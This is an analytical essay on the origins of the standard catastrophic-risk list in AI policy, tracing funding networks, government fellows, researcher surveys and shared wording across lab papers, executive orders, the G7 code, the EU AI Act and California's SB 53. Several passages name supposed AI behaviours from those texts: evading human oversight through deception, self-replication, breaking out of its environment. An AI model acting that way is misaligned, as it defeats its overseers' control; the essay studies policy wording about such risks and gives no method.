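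The nuclear part of the category changed too. In a 2018 report for the think tank RAND, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn asked whether AI in early-warning and targeting systems might push nuclear states towards war. That danger comes from how governments use AI, whereas the nuclear danger in SB 53 is that a model helps someone make or release a weapon. A company that sells to armed forces would prefer SB 53's version, but so would the armed forces, so the change alone doesn't show who wanted it.

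### Cyberattack

The US military was the first sponsor of the cyberattack category. The Pentagon's DARPA announced its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven computers competed, without human help, to find flaws in unfamiliar software, repair their own copies and attack their rivals'. The winner, Mayhem, came from ForAllSecure, a spin-off from Carnegie Mellon University. Mayhem then finished last in a contest against teams of human hackers. The machines relied mostly on automated program analysis and owed little to the large neural networks that the labs now build, but they showed officials what a cyberattack without a human operator might look like. Clapper's 2016 assessment, published when OpenAI was two months old, also listed greater vulnerability to cyberattack among the consequences of wider use of AI.

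The best-known early text is less independent, which matters when it is cited as an outside source for the cyber category. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grew out of a workshop in Oxford. Most of its 26 authors came from universities and nonprofits, but Jack Clark and Dario Amodei were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Another author, Helen Toner, worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had given OpenAI money the year before. Jacob Steinhardt, also an author, had taken part with Amodei in the 2013 discussion at MIRI.

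However, the contents of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* are hard to reconcile with a plot to narrow the agenda. The paper sorted threats into digital, physical and political security. Political security covered surveillance that uses AI to analyze data collected on whole populations, propaganda aimed at individuals, and deception such as faked video. The paper predicted that the effect would be worst in authoritarian states, and said it could also damage democracies. People at OpenAI signed a list that included state surveillance, which the standard list leaves out, and persuasion, which it includes only sometimes.

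Other early warnings from the labs were also broader than the later ones. When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, it cited the risks of fake news, impersonation and spam. In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a catalogue of 21 risks from language models, which began with discrimination. A single entry, under malicious uses, mentioned help with cyberattacks and weapons. If companies had invented the standard list, something like it would probably appear in these documents. The labs could still have shaped the list by selecting from these broader sets of risks.

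### A catastrophe law from 2022

US senators were also thinking about catastrophe in general. Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Congress passed it that December as part of the annual defence bill. It requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the gravest threats to human civilization at least once every ten years. The senators named pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and sudden changes in the climate. They covered AI only with a general phrase about threats from emerging technologies.

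This is good evidence that American legislators could take an interest in rare disasters without prompting from AI companies, since those companies had nothing to gain from a law about supervolcanoes. It is weaker evidence that the interest arose independently of the people who worried about AI. Bostrom had done much to popularise the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", and the Act defines both. RAND carried out the first assessment, published in 2024, and chose AI as the emerging technology to cover.

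### Who paid for the early work

Good had no support from a technology donor, but most later writers on loss of control did. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, gave money to MIRI and later pledged some to OpenAI when it was founded. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and both Bostrom and Russell received grants from it. That December, Musk helped found OpenAI.

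Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, soon became the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find where charity does the most good. Many of the movement's members came to rank AI among the greatest dangers. Open Philanthropy funded Russell's research centre at Berkeley in 2016 and became a major supporter of Bostrom's institute.

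In 2017 Open Philanthropy also gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, later described the grant as support for safety work and pointed out that it bought no shares. The money went from a funder of research on catastrophic risk to a lab, whereas industry capture would involve labs paying researchers for favorable work on the subject.

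In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023), Bordelon reported that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021, together more than three times the grant to OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement of May 2023, had received $5.2 million. A CSET spokesperson told Bordelon that the centre chose its own projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised harms AI was already causing.

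### Fellows in Congress

Most of the reporting was about people the network had placed in government offices. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains specialists and places them in government for a year or two. A 1970 federal law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people placed this way. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, most fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and just one worked on space.

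The three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did several federal departments and two congressional committees. The fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Two fellows attended Schumer's closed forum on AI in September 2023, and Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation.

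Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, told Bordelon that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called it a conflict of interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, feared that Congress would get "one shot" at the subject before losing interest, which would make Calo's point about finite attention more pressing. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, made a similar complaint and added that licences for advanced AI would entrench the companies that could afford them.

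Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The two accounts could both be true, because a funder's stated interest can attract like-minded applicants even if the programme rejects no one for their beliefs.

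Zwetsloot also said he would prefer government offices to have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. He and Levine pointed to older programmes, such as TechCongress, that pay for fellows in the same way. The press sometimes went further than the evidence. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Bordelon had found several of the placements and the OpenAI employee's history on Horizon's website. Horizon was less open about its funding, as Zwetsloot would not say how much still came from Open Philanthropy.

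None of this reporting identifies bill text that a fellow wrote or a harm that a fellow got removed. Blumenthal's case is the most useful to check because his fellow had the most direct tie to a lab. The framework he published with Senator Josh Hawley in September 2023 proposed licences for advanced AI, but it also covered many deployment harms, with protections for children and legal liability for companies whose systems violate privacy or civil rights. His spokesperson said that he made his own decisions and put consumers before industry, and the framework's contents support this.

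### RAND and Jason Matheny

RAND has advised the US government since the 1940s, and its influence on AI policy does not depend on fellows. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the money.

On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott had made that request because the document was not yet final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, especially in biosecurity, and Senator Mitt Romney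 said the testimony had underscored his fear of AI.

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had also played an important part in preparing the executive order on AI that President Biden signed that October. This is the best-documented case of the network reaching a binding government text. But the order covered far more than catastrophe, and officials might have included the subject without RAND's involvement. Hiday had told Bordelon in October that RAND's rules prevented funders from influencing its analysis, and that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. The dates give him some support. Alstott's proposal was already circulating in the month of the first grant, so he had probably been working on it for some time, and the money more likely strengthened his position than created it.

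Matheny's career supports the same point over a longer period. In 2007, long before any lab could have paid him, he published an article on reducing the risk of human extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on how AI could end humanity, quotes his explanation of why societies neglect this risk. He argued that politicians rarely plan beyond the current administration, and that "extinction risks are market failures" because no individual benefits noticeably from paying to reduce them. He concluded that survival might need deliberate policies.

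He then held many of the posts from which such policies could come. He was the founding director of CSET, a member of the national security commission that named pathogens and cyberattacks in 2021, and a technology official in the Biden White House before he moved to RAND. He once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In September 2023 he became one of the five members of the trust that helps govern Anthropic. Hiday said Matheny had no financial interest in that role, and Matheny left the trust in December to avoid the appearance of a conflict. His convictions are plainly his own. But an official who treated the agreement of CSET, the commission and RAND as three separate opinions would have counted Matheny's more than once.

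### A philanthropic network and an industry

Stretton spoke of the fellows as the industry's people, but the two groups want different things. A lab needs revenue and has to answer to investors. Open Philanthropy gives money away, so it can support policies that would cost every lab a great deal of money.

They have disagreed openly. Alstott, Matheny and Altman favoured licences for advanced AI, but Jack Clark of Anthropic said in June 2023 that he opposed them because they looked like "picking winners". Levine argued that rules aimed at frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and spare start-ups, which is roughly how SB 53's thresholds later worked. In November 2023, a month after Bordelon's article, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Toner, the former Open Philanthropy employee, voted to remove him, as did Adam D'Angelo, whom Bordelon had listed as a tie between OpenAI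 and Moskovitz because he also sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Altman was back within five days, after investors and employees took his side. The two votes are evidence that the network was not working for OpenAI.

The line between funders and industry is much harder to draw with Anthropic. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. When Bordelon wrote, Luke Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance and sat on Anthropic's four-person board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, once shared a home with her brother Dario, and joined the company in 2025. Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were three of the five participants in MIRI's 2013 discussion. Amodei went on to run Anthropic, while Muehlhauser and Karnofsky directed much of the money for research on the dangers that such labs create.

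Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funders or their grantees. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his investment into philanthropy, which largely answers the suspicion that he wanted to enrich himself. A subtler problem remains, because he can give more if Anthropic prospers, and the recipients include people who advise governments on how to regulate the company.

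The overlap matters less to the origin of the categories than critics suppose. Open Philanthropy had no part in Good's paper, DARPA's contest or the Security Council's resolution. Its influence came later, when it paid for people who could bring an existing idea to congressional offices, and those people raised only some of the dangers.

### Concern among AI researchers

Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. It dates from 2024 and is the latest in a series that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. In it, 72% of respondents wanted safety research to be given more priority. Alexander's main figure, the share who gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, comes from a question about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

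How far the figure can be trusted depends on the wording of the question. Grace's team asks random subsets of people different versions of it, and published fuller results for the previous year's edition. In that edition, the share answering at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% depending on the version, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The simplest version got a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 people, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. A version that asked only about extinction through people's inability to control AI got a median of 10%. That outcome cannot be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, so the respondents were not reporting settled estimates.

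A common suspicion about such surveys is that worried people are more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses this fairly well for the 2023 edition. The team invited about 20,000 authors to a survey on the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and paid respondents; 15% took part. Among those who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extremely bad outcomes was still 5%. The 2016 edition had also found a median of 5%, when OpenAI had no product to advertise. Self-selection can have a very large effect where nobody guards against it. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median answer to a similar question was in the 40% to 60% range.

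AI Impacts has close ties to the AI safety community and has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Its staff say that funding for such work is easy to find and that they have little reason to please anyone. A more serious objection is that the survey asked about extinction without naming a mechanism by which it would happen. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made this complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He said that he regretted taking part and feared that vague talk of extinction would hide urgent, mundane problems. Grace answered that at least one survey should ask whether researchers are worried about extinction. She and her colleagues also accept that AI experts are not experts in forecasting.

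*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that the AI experts who knew least about the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least worried. Learning the safety arguments may persuade people, or perhaps only people who already find them plausible bother to learn them.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, asking among other questions, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 3,718 written replies into about fifty categories. Only 3.4% of the replies concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. The team criticised Grace's survey for treating researchers as forecasters and for leaving no room for other ways of describing the risk.

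AI Impacts has criticised the London survey in turn, and put its response rate at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which is the share of the 99,516 people invited who started the survey. The 4,260 whose answers they analysed make up just over 4%. The headline figure of 3% also depends on how one sorts the replies. Another 4% concerned alignment and control, and there were separate categories for advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified fears about safety. Together these come to at most 12%, roughly as many as named malicious use. Merging the categories for misuse and careless use has a similar effect, since nearly a quarter of replies mentioned some form of either.

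The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% when asked for a number and still write "fake news" when asked for her greatest worry. But it would be odd for her to give the second answer if she really believed the first, which suggests that many of the percentages express unease more than conviction. In 2023 more than half of Grace's respondents also thought that substantial or extreme concern was justified about each of six scenarios, including false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality.

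Alexander is therefore right that the fear of losing control is common among researchers with no company to promote. But the surveys do not support the idea that governments put loss of control on a short list because the field considered it the most pressing danger. They provide even less support for the rest of the list. Cybercrime was among the top three harms when O'Donovan and colleagues gave respondents a set of options, but security accounted for only 1.2% of the written replies, and none of the fifty or so categories was for biological or chemical weapons. People who worked on weapons added those to the list.

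## How company wording reached commitments and laws

Weapons specialists and philosophers had described most of the dangers on the standard list before the labs took an interest, but they had not drafted rules for AI models. When governments began drafting such rules in 2023, they needed definitions quickly, and people at the labs had already written some. Reading the documents in date order shows how much of that wording governments adopted.

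### Two papers from mid-2023

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al.) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, much as they already tested them for bias and toxic language. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. The other eight, including Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, came from universities and nonprofits. Christiano's Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it.

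They used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of society and politics. Their table had nine dangerous capabilities, considerably more than the standard list: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, building other AI systems, a model's awareness of its own situation, and self-proliferation, in which a model breaks out and runs copies of itself.

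Shevlane and colleagues left out two subjects that they called important. They excluded structural risks, which depend on how an AI system interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about them. They excluded harm from models that do important tasks badly because older kinds of test cover it. This is the clearest case of ease of testing determining the scope of a list. The choice is reasonable for a paper about testing, but a government that adopted the tests would inherit the exclusions without having a good reason to ignore those subjects.

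In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) moved the discussion from testing to law. Two of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. Eight of the 24 authors listed a tie to a company that builds models (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere), and a ninth had done the work as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest were mostly academics and think-tank researchers, along with two lawyers from Akin Gump. The acknowledgements list Clark, Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Helen Toner among those who gave feedback.

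"Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier AI as highly capable general models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It gave four examples of the danger: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, personalised disinformation, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. It also described how company practices might become law. Developers would try out safety practices with academics and civil society, the practices would turn into standards, and the standards could in time "form the basis for substantive regulatory requirements". People from the labs therefore proposed in print something like the entrenchment that some critics describe as hidden, though they also wanted consumer representatives and ethics experts involved.

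Anderljung and colleagues also warned about regulatory capture. They wrote that a regulator without expertise will depend on the companies it regulates for information. They suggested involving many interest groups in rule-making, using independent experts and making officials wait before taking jobs in industry. They also wrote that regulation can strengthen established firms even when officials are competent, and that governments should actively resist this. They wanted rules for frontier models to be part of a wider policy that dealt urgently with the harms of existing systems. These points are to their credit, but the warning covered only what might go wrong once a regulator existed. It did not address the stage they were themselves working at, when a few people choose the dangers a regulator will look for.

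### From the papers to the White House

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House published *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of promises by seven AI companies. The privacy group EPIC lists them in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

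The companies agreed to have people attack their own models to find weaknesses, and to give significant attention to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks;
- cyber capabilities;
- the effects of giving models tools, including control of physical systems;
- the capacity of models to copy themselves;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

Where the promises mentioned particular models, they covered only future ones more powerful than anything then on sale, GPT-4 included.

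Three of the seven companies employed people who had worked on the May paper. One of the five subjects in the commitments, a model copying itself, is close to what the paper calls self-proliferation, though the wording differs. The published documents do not show who proposed the five subjects. The White House describes the commitments both as promises the companies were making and as something the administration had secured from them.

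The next text, Executive Order 14110, is much closer to a company-linked source. President Biden signed the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It created the category "dual-use foundation model" for large general models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Each of the definition's three examples has a counterpart among the four in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

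Anderljung and colleagues had written "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order has "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". "Through means of" is odd, because most people would write "by means of" or "through", and two drafters are unlikely to have chosen it independently before the same two nouns. The weapons example is nearly as close. In the paper, a non-expert can "design and synthesize" weapons, and in the order, non-experts can "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" them. The cyber example differs more, though the order's "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" resembles a footnote in the paper. The order's definition omits the paper's remaining example, personalised disinformation.

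The officials who wrote the definition almost certainly worked from the paper or a closely related text, but the order cites no sources, so this is an inference. RAND staff reportedly helped to prepare the order, and the paper quotes Jason Matheny of RAND calling for licences. Jeff Alstott's licensing proposal had been circulating in Congress since April, so the paper and the order might instead both draw on an earlier memo. Either way, the wording came from a small circle of lab employees and policy researchers who wrote together. It is not known which of them first wrote the phrase, and it could have been an academic.

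The definition had legal effect, because companies training such models had to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Its narrow list determined which models counted as dangerous, but the administration's concerns were broader. Elsewhere in the order, Biden set policy on discrimination in hiring, housing and health care, on the surveillance of workers and on privacy.

Other official bodies then copied the definition. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, used it in a report on models whose weights anyone can download. Experts at CNAS, a Washington think tank, described the three examples as national security risks in published notes (CNAS, 2023). The notes were not an independent review, because two of the paper's authors had listed CNAS as an affiliation and Paul Scharre, one of those experts, had given feedback on a draft of the paper.

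The wording did not last in federal policy. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his own Executive Order 14409 created a category of "covered frontier models" on 2 June 2026, with voluntary oversight and a strong emphasis on cybersecurity. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The administration that discarded the earlier definition thus returned to part of the same list, this time through an intelligence agency. The government's own security priorities explain this more easily than the persistence of a company's phrasing does.

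Biden's order applied its reporting duty, for the time being, to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That figure survived in SB 53, where one government borrowed it from another in almost the same words.

### A missing comma

On the day Biden signed the order, the G7 group of rich democracies released a voluntary code for AI developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Its passages on weapons and cyberattack repeat the White House commitments of July almost word for word. The July text referred to systems that lower barriers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use", and the G7 code uses the same phrase without the comma after "design".

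The same slip appears in *Recital 110* of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, describes the systemic risks of general-purpose models. A shared mistake like this is evidence of copying, and the recital also credits its list to "international approaches", which is close to an acknowledgment. A phrase from a text that seven American companies had signed therefore passed through the G7 into the reasoning of a European law within about a year. This is the best-documented borrowing in the sequence, and the only uncertainty is whether a company or an official wrote the original phrase in July 2023.

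The G7 code and the recital also kept bias and discrimination, which suited the industry less well. Both added disinformation, privacy and threats to democratic values, so neither matches the standard list. The recital is weak evidence that companies narrowed European law, because it is broader than the American promises it copied from.

Another clause in the recital, on "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", began with governments. The phrase comes from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which representatives of 28 countries, including China, and of the European Union agreed at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI that amplifies disinformation.

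The declaration's wording was less independent of the AI companies than the governments that signed it. It expresses special concern about "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. Lab staff and their co-authors had used that word in the title of their July paper, and four labs had named their new Forum after it the same month. A government that adopts the term accepts that the newest and largest models need separate treatment. The signatories still listed housing, employment and justice among the areas where AI already posed significant risks.

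### The safety framework as a legal form

Companies influenced the form of the rules more than the names of the risks. The rules are modeled on the safety framework, an idea METR came up with in 2023. Anthropic published the first one in September of that year. It covered deliberate misuse, such as terrorists creating bioweapons, and models that cause destruction by acting on their own. It sorted models into levels borrowed loosely from the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. OpenAI published a beta version of its framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

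Days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to similar commitments, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the signatories, from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, would set their own thresholds for the most severe threats and would not develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

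Ministers at the summit issued their own statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says their examples of severe risks included helping malicious actors with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through "autonomous replication and adaptation". The ministers got that last phrase from METR, a nonprofit, although one that worked closely with the labs. METR used it to describe what its researchers tested models for.

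Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks, nine of which monitored two to four kinds of risk, drawn from cyber-offense, CBRN, manipulation and loss of control. Most gave no reason for leaving others out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped write, scored above 10% for explaining what they excluded. Cohere was unusual in openly rejecting some categories, judging studies of radiological and nuclear risks and of self-replicating models too immature to rely on.

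The companies made almost no provision for finding new kinds of risk, so a government that used these documents as a template would adopt a fixed list of risks. Several companies also measured their risks against their competitors', which Stelling and colleagues feared could let standards slip across the whole industry at once.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, adopted the labs' document format but did not limit signatories to a fixed list of risks. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the safety chapter describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, appointed by the European Commission to lead the drafting. The first commitment in their chapter is to adopt a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", which resembles the labs' own frameworks. According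 to CSET, signatories must always assess four risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation). They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which Stelling and colleagues found that the companies were not doing.

On manipulation, the EU influenced the companies. Three months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the EU code made it compulsory to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI included the category again in its later governance framework. OpenAI would not have had to do this if it had been able to write its own list of risks into European law.

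The code does share one limit with the labs' frameworks. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, which are the products people build with models, such as a lonely user's chatbot or a landlord's screening tool. The AI Act covers these products in other chapters, separately from the dangers it calls systemic.

By 2025 the two kinds of document had become hard to tell apart. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy for an imaginary developer, uses the European code's four risk categories. It draws mainly on the code's third draft, and to a lesser extent on METR's survey of what the companies' policies have in common.

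### California and New York

SB 53 is the clearest case of a law built on company practice, because the legislators credited that practice in their findings. They made the practice mandatory on the grounds that not all developers were reporting consistently. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

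Earlier versions of the bill required "safety and security protocols", which legislators renamed "frontier AI frameworks" in the text of 5 September 2025, late in the bill's passage. This was one of several revisions they made to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Meta had published a document called the *Frontier AI Framework* that February, but the phrase is generic enough that this could be a coincidence. The same round of revisions folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk".

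The committee's analysts wrote that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company has no duty to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on the market. The group wants stricter rules, but its first argument for guarding against catastrophe is that AI developers have themselves repeatedly said their systems may cause one. Company statements therefore help determine what a law covers even when a critic of the companies quotes them.

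The list of risks in SB 53 has a different origin. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had carried an earlier bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed and the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 already focused on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and crimes that a model might commit with little human supervision. After the veto, the governor commissioned a report led by three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar, and SB 53 was meant to carry out its recommendations. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53. Anthropic supported it, and several industry associations opposed it or demanded changes.

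*California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, groups New York's RAISE Act with the two California bills as a measure aimed only at large frontier developers. The version the New York legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm from CBRN weapons and from crimes, such as murder, assault and theft, that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. No lab's early framework had anything like these crimes, but their inclusion makes sense as the work of state legislators, who write criminal codes.

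### The wording side by side

The table sets out how each text described the three core dangers.

| Text and date | Who wrote it or had a say | CBRN | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | 21 authors, 13 of them at labs | Could "assemble a bioweapon (with human assistance)" | Finds and exploits vulnerabilities, evades detection | Can "break out of its local environment" |
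| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | 24 authors, eight with ties to model developers | Lets "a non-expert" design and synthesize biological or chemical weapons | "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The administration and seven companies | "lower barriers to entry" for weapons; biological, chemical, radiological | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Models that "self-replicate" |
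| G7 code, October 2023 | G7 governments | As in the commitments, plus nuclear | As in the commitments, with "enable" for "aid" | Models that copy themselves or train other models |
| White House, Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | The administration; reported help from RAND | "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts"; all four kinds of weapon | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation |
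| UK government, Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Concern about "biotechnology" | Concern about "cybersecurity" | "unintended issues of control" |
| European Commission, Recital 110, 2024 | EU legislators | As in the G7 code | Close to the G7 code | Bletchley's phrase, plus self-replication |
| UK government, Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Governments at the summit | Helping malicious actors "acquire or use chemical or biological weapons" | Not among the examples | "ability to evade human oversight" |
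| EU code of practice, as summarised by CSET, July 2025 | Experts appointed by the Commission | CBRN threats | Cyber offence | Loss of control |
| State of California, SB 53, September 2025 | Legislators, after an expert report | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon | A cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |

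Nuclear weapons are missing from the White House commitments and from the examples in both papers, but they appear in both texts of 30 October 2023. "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) is a military and civil-defence abbreviation, so officials probably added nuclear weapons to complete the set, although OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for all four kinds that spring. The novice with a chatbot became the "non-expert" in the executive order. SB 53's test is instead whether the model gives expert-quality help.

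The cyber wording is the most stable, and most of the entries up to 2024 include vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Hackers and defenders had used those terms for decades, so their recurrence alone is weak evidence of copying. The wording on control varies the most. Depending on the text, the concern is a model that escapes, copies itself, deceives people or misreads what they want. This variety suggests that governments did not get a finished definition from a company.

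### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House published the companies' commitments. The Forum followed from their promise to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards and sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The commitments also provided for technical working groups. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum the following year.

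The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum's three tasks are to identify best practices and support standards, advance the science of AI safety, and help industry, government, academics and civil society share information.

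The Forum concentrates on risks to public safety and security, above all CBRN and advanced cyber threats. This is narrower than what the companies had promised the White House. Under the July text, the shared standards were also to cover "societal risks", with the risk management framework of NIST, the federal standards institute, as a model. The White House list already contained weapons and cyberattack. The Forum kept those and left out bias and discrimination, a choice it made for its members without any government asking for it.

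The Frontier Model Forum's publications have a similar focus. Its technical report *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, which it promotes on its home page, describes how companies assess models for CBRN, cyber and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and "capabilities of concern". *FMF Information Sharing* gives the same three examples of such capabilities. A progress update followed in February 2026. In May the Forum published an issue brief on reporting and responding to incidents, a subject on which SB 53 already imposed duties.

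Government texts contain very little trace of the Forum, though some would be expected if it had dictated the list. The G7 code, the Bletchley Declaration, Recital 110 and SB 53 do not name it. The G7 code does call on organisations to "establish or join mechanisms" for shared standards, which clearly echoes the American promise. Stelling and colleagues cite the Forum's 2024 study of the common elements of safety frameworks alongside similar work by METR and Britain's AI Safety Institute, so it is one of several sources on what a framework should contain. The claim that the Forum was the main source of the standard list has the weakest documentary support of any in this debate, and individual companies are more likely to have shaped it.

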